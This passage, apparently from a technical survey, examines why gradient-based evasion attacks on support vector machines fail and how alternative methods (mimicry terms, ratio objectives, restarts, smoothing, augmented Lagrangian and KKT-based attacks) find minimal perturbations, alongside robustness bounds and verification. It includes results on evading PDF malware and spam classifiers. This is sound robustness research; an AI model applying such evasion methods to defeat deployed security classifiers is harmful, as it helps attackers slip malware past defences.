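The search starts on the far side of the peak, where the slope of f is −0.74, so the quickest way to lower f is to move right, away from the boundary. Gradient descent moves right until it stops at 2.77, where the distance term balances the remaining slope. To reach the better minimum at −0.79, it would first have to increase the objective, which it cannot do.

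The other two failures occur with the same classifier under different settings. If μ is above about 0.134, the unflipped minimum is the lower of the two, so even a search that always finds the lowest value would return an input with its original label. If the attack starts at x = 5 with μ = 0.1, the slope of f is −0.0000009, and the search stops after moving 0.0000045.

Nearly flat regions like this are common with RBF kernels. Two images that differ by 0.3 at each of 784 pixels have a kernel value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ when γ = 0.5. Far from all the support vectors, f tends to the constant b.

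The sign of b then determines whether moving into empty space flips the label. With b = −0.1 in the example, f becomes negative at 2.52, so the search that stopped at 2.77 has flipped the label. This perturbation is also much shorter than one across the other boundary, which now lies at 0.07. With b = 0 or b = 0.1, the input stays in class +1 however far right it moves.

### Why a different weight or exponent does not help

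The search starts at x' = x = 2, where the distance term has zero slope, so μ does not affect the direction of the first step. To the right of 2, the hinge term keeps falling and the distance term can only pull the point back towards 2. Descent with small steps therefore never moves to the left of 2.

| μ | Descent from 2 stops at | Lowest point of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 2.26, not flipped |
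| 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.61, not flipped |
| 0.1 | 2.77 | −0.79, flipped |
| 0.01 | 3.28 | −1.01, flipped |
| 0.001 | 3.71 | −1.03, flipped |

Lowering μ moves the global minimum across the boundary but sends the search farther in the wrong direction. Bisection on μ would lower it after every failure, so each round would end farther from the boundary than the last.

Changing the exponent multiplies the slope of the hinge term by p[hinge]^(p−1), which is positive, so the direction stays the same for every p. With p = 3 and μ = 0.1, descent stops at 3.03. Raising κ has no effect on the direction either. (Exponents below 1 can add local minima of their own, even with a linear SVM.)

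The adaptive step in the main part of Montalbano and Banchi's paper has the same difficulty. Each step moves the point by |f| divided by the length of the gradient. Starting from x = 2, the point moves to 2.50, 2.83, 3.11 and 3.34, and continues without end. Montalbano and Banchi stop the iteration after a maximum number of steps, which they advise keeping small so that the perturbation stays small.

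### A term that attracts the search to the other class

Biggio and colleagues described this problem in 2013. Their distance-limited gradient attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t against it.
3. If the point is now farther than d_max from the original, project it back onto the limit.
4. Stop when the objective barely falls any more.

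According to the paper, descent may end in a flat region far from the data, where the point may or may not have changed class. Scaling the gradient keeps the steps from shrinking in flat regions but does not correct a wrong direction. The printed stopping test also subtracts the two values in the wrong order, so it would end the search after its first successful step.

They therefore add a term that rewards similarity to known examples of the other class:

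minimise f(x') − (λ/n) Σ k((x' − x_i)/h) subject to d(x', x) ≤ d_max.

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier puts in the class the attacker wants. It is a kernel density estimate, which is high where such samples are common. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term is called mimicry, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

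The effect of adding this term to the one-dimensional objective depends heavily on h. If the training point at −1 is the only sample, the density kernel is exp(−(x' + 1)²/h). With h = 9 and λ = 4, descent from 2 passes over the place where the hill was and ends at −0.84, with the label flipped. With h = 1, the density estimate is as flat at x = 2 as the classifier's own kernel at that distance, and λ would have to be about 1,000 to reverse the search direction.

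Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits, with a linear SVM that separated 3s from 7s. They trained it on 100 images of 784 pixels, each pixel with a grey level from 0 to 255, and let the attack change the total grey level by up to 5,000 in steps of 10. Without the density term, the attack soon made the SVM misclassify a 3, though the image looked little like a 7. With the term weighted at λ = 10, f fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The term was unnecessary here because the gradient of a linear SVM already points straight at the boundary.

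The larger experiment was on malware in PDF files. It used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split five times into equal training and test sets, and represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. The measure of success was the share of malicious files that got past the classifier when its threshold allowed 0.5% false alarms.

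Without the density term, the attack got nearly all files past the linear SVM with 5 to 10 added keywords. It raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword to its cap of 100, then moved on to the next. RBF SVMs were harder to evade, and neural networks were harder still. The paper attributes the neural networks' resistance to flat regions where the search stopped after a few steps.

Adding the density term (λ = 500, h = 10) made the attack on linear SVMs less successful for a given number of added keywords, because the term diverted the search from the direct route. It made the attack on an RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more successful when the attacker knew the trained model, and the gain was larger for neural networks. This is good evidence that at least some of the RBF SVM's apparent resistance was due to the search failing.

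However, the gain was not general. In their 2014 chapter on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues report no significant improvement against the RBF SVM when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 samples. They add that the term can make the attack miss empty regions where the label flips. In the example with b = −0.1, the term with λ = 4 and h = 9 would pull the input across to the other training point, although moving it 0.52 to the right would have been enough to flip the label.

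### How often descent fails, by kernel width

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how the failure depends on γ. For one support vector from each class, they derive the γ at which a component of the gradient changes sign. In the one-dimensional example, with equal coefficients, their formula gives (ln 3)/8, or about 0.137. Below that value, the support vector at −1 affects the slope at x = 2 more than the one at 1 does, despite being three times as far away, so descent moves toward the boundary. The example has γ = 1, so descent moves away from it.

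The experiments tested gradient descent on two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. The two-class MNIST tests used pairs of digits from a subset of 10,000 images for training. An attack counted as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps, since longer attacks altered the images too obviously. These are the results for the digits 3 and 4.

| γ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
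|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 3 to 4 | 100% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 53.4% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Success, 4 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy without attack | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The other data sets showed the same trend. On USPS, the success rate for turning a 6 into a 7 fell from 92.9% at γ = 0.01 to 8.2% at γ = 0.06. On Spambase, the success rate for getting spam past the filter fell from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100. Every attack on linear SVMs on MNIST succeeded.

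Han and Rubinstein call the drop a phase transition. The term fits the MNIST attacks from 1 to 2 better than those from 3 to 4, where success declined gradually. From 1 to 2, the success rate fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. Some of the successful attacks also needed large changes to the image. When Han and Rubinstein limited the total change to 39.2 and the change to any one pixel to 0.3, the success rate from 3 to 4 at γ = 0.01 fell from 100% to 34.5%.

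They attribute the trend to the gap between the classes. If support vectors of opposite classes are far apart compared with the kernel's width, descent moves the input out of reach of its own class before the other class has any influence. To predict this without running an attack, they measure the share of support vectors that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector from the other class. For attacks from 3 to 4, this share falls from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 61.7% at 0.05 and 0.29% at 0.125, and the success rate falls with it. The share predicts success poorly elsewhere. For USPS attacks from 1 to 0 at γ = 0.06, it is 98.3%, but the success rate is 8.0%.

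A large γ alone doesn't stop the attack. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the Python security library SecML, attacks an RBF SVM with γ = 100 on two-dimensional data scaled from 0 to 1. The classes form dense clusters, with 1,000 training points in total, and projected gradient descent changes the chosen input's predicted class after 39 gradient evaluations. A version that also searches for a good step length needs only 6.

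### A ratio instead of a difference

A multiclass SVM can compute a separate score for each class and choose the class with the highest. Gradient descent lowers the top score f₁, but the second-highest score f₂ may fall with it and never overtake it. Han and Rubinstein object to minimizing the difference f₁ − f₂ for the same reason, and propose minimizing the ratio f₁/f₂ instead.

On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. The average total change was about 17.8, almost the same as for the few inputs on which ordinary descent had succeeded. Adversarial examples were therefore nearby for the other inputs too, and the low success rates at large γ reflect gradient descent's failure to find them more than the classifier's robustness.

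An example with two Gaussian class scores shows why the ratio works. If f₁ = exp(−(x − 1)²) and f₂ = exp(−(x + 1)²), the difference f₁ − f₂ slopes the wrong way at x = 2, as before. The ratio f₁/f₂ is exp(4x), which falls steadily to the left from any starting point.

The method needs both scores to be positive. On USPS it succeeded on only 71.2% of inputs, against 38.2% for ordinary descent, because the second-highest score was always negative. The downhill direction for the ratio is

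(f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁)/f₂²,

and when f₂ is negative this raises f₁, the score the attacker wants to lower. Against a radial basis function network, where f₂ was negative too, the ratio did slightly worse than ordinary descent, with 74.1% against 79.9%.

For a two-class SVM the ratio is useless, because the two scores are f and −f and their ratio is always −1. An attacker could instead split f into the sum over the support vectors of class +1 and the sum over those of class −1, and use the ratio of the two sums. When b = 0, the label flips exactly where this ratio drops below 1. Han and Rubinstein don't test this variant. A nonzero b would have to be added to one of the sums, which would make the ratio flat again far from the data.

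### Other starting points

The simplest remedy for a local minimum is to rerun the search from a different starting point, while still measuring distance from the original input. In the example with μ = 0.1, every start to the left of 0.94 leads to the flipped minimum. A random start within 1.5 of x has a 15% chance of landing in that region, so ten starts have about an 80% chance of reaching the minimum at least once. Random starts within 1 of x never reach it.

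Random starts are much less useful in high dimensions. In a 16 × 16 image, a random step of length r typically moves the point only r/16 along any given direction. If the same hill lay along one direction, a typical random step would have to be about 17 long to get past it, but two images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 16 apart.

An input of the other class is a better starting point because its label is already flipped. From −1, descent with μ = 0.1 moves right and stops at −0.79. Starting there also works with much larger weights, because the flipped minimum remains a local minimum until μ reaches about 0.37, well above the value at which it stops being the lowest point. With μ = 0.36, the search from −1 ends at −0.04, only 2% farther from x than the boundary. A perfect global search with that weight would return an unflipped input, so here the attacker does better with a local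 search that starts from an input of the other class.

Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, used starts of this kind to win a competition. The target was a neural network that sorted 5,000 simulated particle collisions into two types. They ran 150 rounds of 20 parallel searches, and in each round they could start ten of the searches at random points on the line between the input and a random example of the other class. They found these starts effective on the hardest inputs, where the local gradient did not give a useful direction. In the one-dimensional example, about 65% of the points on the line from 2 to −1 lead to the flipped minimum.

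The competition score multiplied the share of flipped labels by a factor that fell as the average perturbation grew. One long gradient search scored 0.934, a single round of the full method 0.956 and all 150 rounds 0.9756. The share of flipped labels reached 100% within a few rounds, so the later rounds mostly shortened perturbations that already flipped labels. The other-class starts were not tested separately from the other variations. The full run took 3,000 searches of 2,500 steps each and several hours on a graphics processor. On the quantum hardware that Montalbano and Banchi used, one extra search of 100 gradient steps would take three months.

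### Smoothing the decision function

Smoothing the loss can also help the search get past a local minimum. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists averaging the loss over random changes to the input among the remedies for noisy gradients. The same averaging can remove a local minimum if the changes are large enough.

For an RBF kernel, the attacker can compute the average exactly. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ replaces γ with γ/(1 + 2γσ²) and multiplies every support vector's term by the same factor. So the attacker can keep the coefficients, compute f with the smaller γ, and run the search on that.

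In the example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 while keeping μ at 0.1 moves the search from 2 to about 0.2. Continuing from there with γ = 1 leads to the flipped minimum at −0.79. The smoothing must be strong, because any γ above Han and Rubinstein's value of 0.137 still moves the search to the right. Using γ = 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 2.1, which is more than the distance between the two training points. With many support vectors, smoothing on that scale could also blur away the nearest part of the boundary.

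A quantum kernel generally has no γ to lower. The attacker would have to average many separately measured values of f at every step.

### Searching without gradients

SPSA needs no gradient, but it can still get stuck in local minima. It estimates the slope from function values at two points on either side of the current one, and the estimate converges to the true slope as the two points move closer together. At x = 2, points 0.5 away on either side give a slope of −0.67 and send the search right, as the gradient does. Points 2.5 away give +0.13 and send it left, because one of them lies beyond the boundary. In this example, SPSA helps only if the two points are at least as far from the current one as the boundary is.

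Methods that keep a population of candidates can search more widely. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) compared seven of them on image classifiers. The objective was the logarithm of the true class's probability plus a weighted squared distance. They first tried to show that this objective has many local minima by attacking each image repeatedly with a local method, which raised random pixels until the label flipped and then lowered each changed pixel as far as possible. Different runs gave different perturbations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure would also give varied results on a linear classifier, depending on which pixels it raised.

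Their comparison does show how much a population search depends on the weight. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 of a classical evolutionary algorithm that could change each pixel by up to 0.2.

| Distance weight | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 57% | 97% | 92% | 75% | 64% |

A small distance penalty helped, which is unexpected because it does nothing to flip the label. The paper suggests that the penalty pulls the candidates towards small perturbations that still cross the boundary. However, without the penalty, every successful run on CIFAR-10 had succeeded at the start, so the search that followed added nothing, and the paper doesn't explain why.

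Each run could test 500 candidates in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 250,000 function evaluations. This is feasible on an ordinary SVM but would take almost four years on the same quantum hardware.

### Working out which failure has happened

After a failed attack, the attacker can repeat the search from the same start with the distance-penalty weight μ set to 0. If the label flips, the original weight was too large; otherwise, lowering it would not help. Pintor and colleagues run the equivalent test on attacks with a distance limit by removing the limit. An unlimited attack should always succeed because it can reach inputs of every class, so failure suggests that the search is stuck in a bad local minimum or a flat region. In the example, the search with μ = 0 moves right indefinitely and never flips the label.

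The standard gradient attack in four widely used libraries also had a simpler fault. It returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had flipped the label. It makes sense to rule this out before attributing a failure to the objective.

The size of the gradient helps to distinguish a flat region from a local minimum. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tracks gradient size over the whole attack. Here the gradient should be that of f alone, since the gradient of the full objective is zero at any minimum. When the search starts from x = 2, the size of f's gradient falls from 0.74 to 0.15 by the time the search stops, whereas from x = 5 it is negligible from the first step.

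Rounding may also make the gradient zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in neural networks trained on voting data to limited numerical precision, and overcame them by changing the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, an RBF kernel value rounds to zero once γ times the squared distance exceeds about 104, which is a distance of about 10.2 when γ = 1.

A gradient can be accurate without being useful to the search. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares computed gradients with slopes measured between nearby points in ten random directions per image. The mismatch was small and the median gradient length was 1.67, which the paper presents as a sign that the gradients are informative. The one-dimensional example would pass this test at x = 2, where the slope of −0.74 is correct but leads away from the boundary.

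*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) requires a claim of robustness to pass four checks. An attack with 20 times the normal distance limit must succeed, SPSA must not find a higher loss than the gradient attack, the loss must not fall as the limit grows, and the gradient attack must do better than a random perturbation. If the example's attacker minimises f within a distance of 3 of x = 2, the gradient attack ends at 5, where f is almost zero. The check with the larger limit detects the failure because the attack still doesn't flip the label. The random perturbation check detects it one time in six, when the perturbation lands to the left of 0. The other two checks pass, because SPSA with closely spaced points moves in the same wrong direction as the gradient attack, and f keeps falling as the limit grows, which means the loss keeps rising.

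All 50 of the paper's test cases passed all four checks, but the check on growing limits could not have failed, because it keeps the best result from every smaller limit and so the reported loss can never fall. When the attacks were run independently at each limit, the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 distinct cases. In the other five, an attack with a larger limit found a worse point, which is a sign of local minima or of a search that stopped too early.

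Comparing several attacks on the same input can reveal failures that such checks miss. Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA alongside gradient attacks on kernel machines in 2026 for this reason. *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of function and gradient evaluations and measures how close each comes to the optimal solution. It found implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) recommend using its ranking to choose an attack before testing a classifier. For an SVM, a comparison that takes little computation is to run one search from the original input and another from an input of the other class. If only the second flips the label, the first has failed, regardless of its gradients. If both fail, the classifier may still be vulnerable, since Pintor and colleagues caution that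 passing every test rules out only the known kinds of failure.

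## Can a small perturbation be found without choosing a weight?

The combined objective needs a weight only because it replaces the requirement that the label flip with a penalty. Other attacks keep the requirement and determine how far the input moves using the value of f, a distance limit, or a multiplier they compute themselves.

### Repeated linear steps

One alternative is the step that treats the curved boundary as flat near the current point x', repeated until the label flips:

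δ = −f(x') ∇f(x')/‖∇f(x')‖².

The length of this step is |f|/‖∇f‖. Montalbano and Banchi take the rule from Li, Liu, Yan and Yang, who used it against SVMs in 2022. DeepFool applies the same idea to neural networks. Li and Liu also apply attacks designed for deep networks to SVMs in *Kernel Optimization in SVM for Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*.

For the classifier with the circular boundary, the first step from (2, 0) leads to (1.25, 0), and the next two lead to (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0). The points approach the circle quickly but always from outside, so the label never flips. DeepFool multiplies the finished perturbation by 1.02, which moves the input across the boundary to (0.98, 0). Montalbano and Banchi suggest switching to the plain gradient step −ηy∇f, with a larger constant η, once the adaptive steps become very small. For their main experiments they used η = 0.01 throughout.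 The attack took fewer than 50 steps on the smaller quantum circuit and up to about 1,270 on the larger one.

A linear step can also go much too far. Moving one training point of the circular classifier from (√2, 0) to (2√2, 0) stretches the boundary into an ellipse, with

f(x) = x₁²/4 + x₂² − 1.

For example, the input (0.5, 0.1) lies inside the ellipse and belongs to class −1. At this point f = −0.93 and the gradient has length 0.32, so the step has length 2.90 and leads to (2.76, 1.91). This flips the label, so the attack stops, although a perturbation of length 0.86 would have been enough. The gradient is small near the centre of the ellipse, which makes the boundary look farther away than it is.

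Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, correct for this by replacing |f| in the step with an adjustable number, which they find by bisection so that the step ends on the boundary. In the example, this replaces 0.93 with 0.33 and shortens the step to 1.05. The step still uses the gradient direction at the starting point, so the perturbation remains 22% longer than necessary.

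They also make the step respect limits on the input. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −1 and both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1. From (0.9, 0.1), the ordinary step leads to (0.648, −0.236). Clipping the second coordinate to 0 leaves f at 0.94, so the label does not change. The constrained step also sets the second coordinate to 0, but it compensates by lowering the first to 0.333, which reaches the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this is the shortest permitted perturbation, and finding it takes little more than sorting the coordinates.

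### A distance limit instead of a weight

The attacker can also use a distance-limited attack like that of Biggio and colleagues, and bisect on the limit r to find a short perturbation:

1. Choose an r large enough for the attack to succeed.
2. Run the distance-limited attack.
3. If the label flips, lower r. If it does not, raise r.
4. Repeat until the largest failed limit and the smallest successful one are close enough together.

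For the linear example at distance D = 1, ten searches starting from r = 4 lower the limit to 1.008. Bisection on μ gave similar precision, but because r is already a distance, the attacker can choose the precision in advance.

With a limit, the search can also find perturbations that it cannot find with any weight. For the RBF classifier with γ = 4, bisection on μ could find no perturbation shorter than 1.81. With a limit of 1.05, the search goes straight to −0.05, just past the boundary at 0. But a limit does not help when the gradient leads the wrong way. In the earlier example with γ = 1 and a start at x = 2, the search moves away from the boundary for any r, so bisection keeps raising the limit.

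Repeating the whole attack for every limit is slow, so newer attacks adjust the limit as they go. *Adversarial Frontiers* describes one called APGD_min. Its first limit is the linear estimate |f|/‖∇f‖, which would be 2.90 for the ellipse. The limit shrinks towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far after each step that flips the label, and grows after any other step. These adjustments get smaller over time, and at set points the attack halves its step size and restarts from its best result.

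### Solving for the multiplier

For a linear SVM, the shortest perturbation has a closed form, so no search is needed. Su and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of classes from two image datasets, using an ordinary laptop.

| | MNIST, 0 against 1 | CIFAR-10, dog against truck |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 12,665 | 3,891 |
| Time to train the SVM | 1.37 s | 53.49 s |
| Time to compute a perturbation | 0.0005 s | 0.03 s |
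| Mean length of an image | 8.79 | 30.45 |
| Mean length of the perturbation | 1.74 | 0.13 |

The perturbation's length is about 20% of the image's length for the digits and 0.4% for the photographs. When there are more than two classes, Su and colleagues compute the input's distance to each plane that separates its class from another, and step to the nearest plane.

A kernel SVM has no such formula, but the nearest boundary point still has to satisfy certain equations. *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* minimises ‖δ‖² subject to y f(x + δ) ≤ −ε, where ε is a small positive number. The optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, reduce to

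2δ + c y ∇f(x + δ) = 0 and y f(x + δ) = −ε, with c > 0.

The first equation requires δ to be perpendicular to the boundary at the point where δ reaches it. The multiplier c corresponds to 1/μ, but it is an unknown, solved for along with δ. An image with 784 pixels gives 785 equations in 785 unknowns, which the paper passes to MATLAB's general equation solver, fsolve. The equations use |c| in place of c so that the multiplier cannot be negative.

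Unlike a target depth of 1, this requirement can always be met if ε is small enough, since any correctly classified training point of the other class meets it. On 366 MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the method flipped every label when ε was above 10⁻⁵ for a linear kernel, 10⁻⁶ for an RBF kernel and 10⁻⁷ for a polynomial one. It also flipped every label on CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks with an RBF kernel when ε was above 10⁻⁵. The failures at smaller ε probably come from the solver's tolerance, which can leave the point slightly on the original side of the decision boundary.

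A perturbation can satisfy the equations without being the shortest. For the ellipse and the input (0.5, 0.1), with ε close to 0, the equations have four solutions, all with positive multipliers.

| Multiplier c | Boundary point | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | (0.64, 0.95) | 0.86 |
| 1.11 | (0.69, −0.94) | 1.06 |
| 3.00 | (2.00, −0.05) | 1.50 |
| 5.00 | (−2.00, −0.02) | 2.50 |

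An equation solver may return any of these, depending on where it starts. The point at 2.50 is the farthest on the ellipse, and it is among the solutions because the line to the farthest point also meets the boundary at a right angle. The paper acknowledges that the optimum is only one of the KKT points, yet it concludes that its perturbations are the smallest of any method. It reports no perturbation lengths or run times for nonlinear SVMs to support this.

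### Updating the multiplier during the search

Augmented Lagrangian attacks also treat the multiplier as unknown, but they correct it step by step. Let h be the amount by which the input still fails to fool the classifier, for example y f(x')/‖w‖. The attack of Rony and colleagues minimises the distance plus a penalty function of h, which they chose so that its slope is

- c + 2cρh + ρ²h²/2 when h is positive, and
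- c/(1 − ρh)² when h is negative.

The parameter ρ controls how sharply the slope changes. At every step, the current slope becomes the new estimate of c, so c rises while the attack is failing and falls once it succeeds. Suppose c = ρ = 1 and the input starts at a distance of 1 from a linear boundary, so h = 1. The slope is then 3.5, which becomes the new c. If the input next crosses the boundary to a depth of 0.2, the slope falls to 2.43.

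Setting c directly to each new slope makes it fluctuate, so Rony and colleagues average each new slope with the previous value of c. On one MNIST digit, this reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. If the attack has found no adversarial example and h has fallen by less than 5% over the last ten steps, they also multiply ρ by 1.2. The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation from the whole run.

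The attack still has settings, but Rony and colleagues used the same ones for every network and data set. Only the averaging factor depends on the number of steps, and only the size of the first step depends on the kind of distance. On three networks for each data set, they compared the attack with others that search over a weight or a limit. The lengths below are medians, averaged across networks. The passes are forward and backward runs of the network per image.

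| Attack | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: passes | ImageNet: length | ImageNet: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, nine weights | 0.40 | 15,950 | 0.57 | 14,494 |
| Distance limit with bisection | 0.38 | 10,666 | 0.34 | 12,164 |
| Linear steps with projection (FAB), 100 steps | 0.41 | 1,201 | 0.35 | 2,710 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 100 steps | 0.40 | 200 | 0.38 | 200 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 |

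On ImageNet, 100 steps of the augmented Lagrangian attack found perturbations a third shorter than those from the full weight search, with about a seventieth of the computation. Giving Carlini and Wagner's attack ten times as many steps per weight did not shorten its perturbations. On MNIST its average success rate was 40%, mostly because it succeeded on just 3% of inputs for one of the four networks. Rony and colleagues used a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply.

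All of these classifiers are neural networks. An attacker can use the same method against an SVM by replacing the network's scores with f, but the ranking might differ with an RBF kernel, where flat regions could stop all of these attacks.

### Combining attacks

No single attack finds the shortest perturbation for every input, so evaluators now run several and keep the shortest result for each. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, works out how to divide a fixed amount of computation among the attacks. Its pool contains seven attacks, none of which searches over a fixed weight. The method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever block of computation brings the greatest improvement per pass. Each block can go to a new attack, more steps for an existing one, a random restart, or a run aimed at a particular wrong class.

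The tests used 30 neural networks trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network. The method selected its combinations of attacks using 17 of the networks and was then tested on the other 13. For Euclidean distance, the largest combination uses 12,000 passes per image. About half go to a primal-dual attack, which also updates a multiplier as it runs, and a quarter each to the augmented Lagrangian attack and APGD_min.

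The paper scores a combination by plotting the share of inputs still correctly classified against perturbation size, then comparing this curve with the one from running the entire pool at full length, which scores 100%. On the 13 unseen networks, the average score for Euclidean distance was 98.8% with 4,000 passes and 99.6% with 12,000. The larger combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. At the standard distance limits, it left accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average than AutoAttack did. For one ImageNet network, accuracy under attack fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

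A score of 100% means only that a combination matches the best attacks in the pool, and there may be a shorter perturbation that they all miss. This matters for SVMs with narrow kernels, because every attack in the pool follows gradients and they could all fail in the same way.

More computation can shorten the best known perturbation but never lengthen it. The paper uses this to save time when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence looks worse after 4,000 passes than the old one did after 12,000, further attacks on the new defence cannot reverse the result. Stronger attacks on the old defence could still reverse it, because the old defence's measured robustness is also an upper bound.

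### Proving that a perturbation is the shortest

To show that a perturbation is the shortest, the attacker needs a proof that nothing shorter works. For a quadratic boundary, the multiplier can supply one. Take the first solution for the ellipse, with c = 0.89 and length 0.86, and consider the function

L(x') = ‖x' − x‖² − c f(x').

L has curvature 2 − c/2 in one direction and 2 − 2c in the other. Both are positive here, so L has a single minimum, which the KKT equations place at (0.64, 0.95). Since f is zero there, the minimum value of L equals the squared length of the perturbation. At any other point that has changed class, f is zero or positive, so the squared distance is at least L, which is at least this minimum. No smaller perturbation can therefore change the class. The other three solutions have c above 1, which makes 2 − 2c negative, so this argument does not apply to them.

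L is also a weighted sum, but it uses the raw decision function instead of the hinge. At the correct weight, the point that minimizes L is provably the smallest perturbation. The same calculation works for any quadratic decision function once the coordinates are aligned with its axes, because each coordinate of x' then depends only on c. This leaves one equation in one unknown, however many pixels the image has.

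For other kernels, the usual approach is to prove a lower bound on the length. Hein and Andriushchenko use the fact that f has to change by |f(x)| before the label can flip, and that it cannot change faster than its steepest slope. For a two-class SVM, their theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than

min(R, |f(x)| / max ‖∇f‖)

changes the label, where the maximum covers all points within R of x. Any R gives a valid bound, so they search for the R that gives the largest. The fraction is the length of the linear step, with the steepest gradient nearby in place of the gradient at x. For a linear SVM the two are equal and the bound is exact.

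When the boundary is curved, the theorem's lower bound on the distance to it can be smaller than the true distance. In the small RBF classifier with training points at 1 and −1 and γ = 0.5, the boundary is at distance 1 from x = 1, but the lower bound is 0.76 if the attacker knows the steepest slope exactly. That slope is hard to compute in many dimensions, so Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula that bounds it for Gaussian (RBF) kernels. Using this formula reduces the lower bound to 0.62. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 1, the attacker then knows that the smallest possible perturbation has a length between 0.62 and 1.

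The formula adds up a separate worst case for every pair of training points, even though those worst cases may occur at different places. With thousands of points, the sum can greatly overstate the slope, and Hein and Andriushchenko call the bound "not very tight". The bound is also slow to compute, so in their MNIST experiments with 60,000 training points, they computed guarantees only for the best parameter settings.

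*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) instead checks a whole region of inputs. Its tool, SAVer, bounds f over the region. If f cannot change sign there, no perturbation within the region can flip the label. In the RBF example, every input within 0.5 of x = 1 has a kernel value of at least 0.88 with the training point at 1, and at most 0.32 with the one at −1. The two points have equal and opposite coefficients, so f is positive throughout the region. Repeating the check for larger regions proves robustness for every distance below 1, which closes the gap.

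This works so well because both worst cases occur at the same point, the one nearest the boundary. With many support vectors in many dimensions, they usually occur at different points, so separate limits become too pessimistic. SAVer reduces the problem by also tracking how each quantity depends on the input coordinates. When SAVer cannot prove that an input is robust, a short perturbation may or may not exist.

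### When the weighted sum is still convenient

A weighted sum is easy to adapt to unusual measures of distance, whereas projecting onto a distance limit is simple for Euclidean distance but may be hard for a measure of how similar two images look to people. Rony and colleagues tested one such measure, LPIPS, which compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images. On CIFAR-10, a weighted sum with a search over nine weights reached a median distance of 0.0047, while an attack designed for LPIPS limits, with bisection on the limit, reached 0.0539. The augmented Lagrangian attack reached 0.0060 with about a seventh of the weighted sum's computation. On ImageNet, it reached a smaller distance than the weighted sum, 0.0113 against 0.0207.

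Extra goals can be added just as easily. For example, Biggio and colleagues' term for similarity to the other class can be added to the sum, whereas the closed formula and the KKT equations would have to be rederived. If the exponent is above 1 and the input has no limits, the sum is also smooth enough for standard unconstrained solvers.

When the kernel has no usable gradient, the case Montalbano and Banchi had in mind, the argument for the weighted sum depends on the optimiser. Linear steps and the KKT equations need ∇f. COBYLA needs only function values and accepts constraints directly, so an attacker could use it to minimise ‖δ‖² subject to y f(x + δ) ≤ −ε without choosing a weight. SPSA in its basic form does not accept this constraint, so the weighted sum is easier to use with it.

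An attacker can try to shorten the perturbation from any attack by bisecting along the straight line back to the original input. Evaluating f seven times locates a boundary crossing to within 1% of the line's length, which would take about an hour on the quantum processor that Montalbano and Banchi used. For the RBF classifier with γ = 4, bisection reduces the weighted sum's perturbation from 1.81 to just over 1. In one dimension, the line back is the only route, so no shorter perturbation exists. For an image, the nearest boundary point may lie in a different direction, and bisection along the line will not find it.

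## What have experiments on support vector machines shown?

Montalbano and Banchi tested their attacks using 600 medical images, 290 of hands and 310 of breasts, each reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. They trained the SVMs on 500 images and kept 100 for testing. The larger of their two quantum circuits encodes all 256 pixels, and the smaller encodes 80 numbers that keep more than 94% of the variance between images. Before any attack, the SVM with the larger circuit classified 99 of the 100 test images correctly, and the one with the smaller circuit classified all 100.

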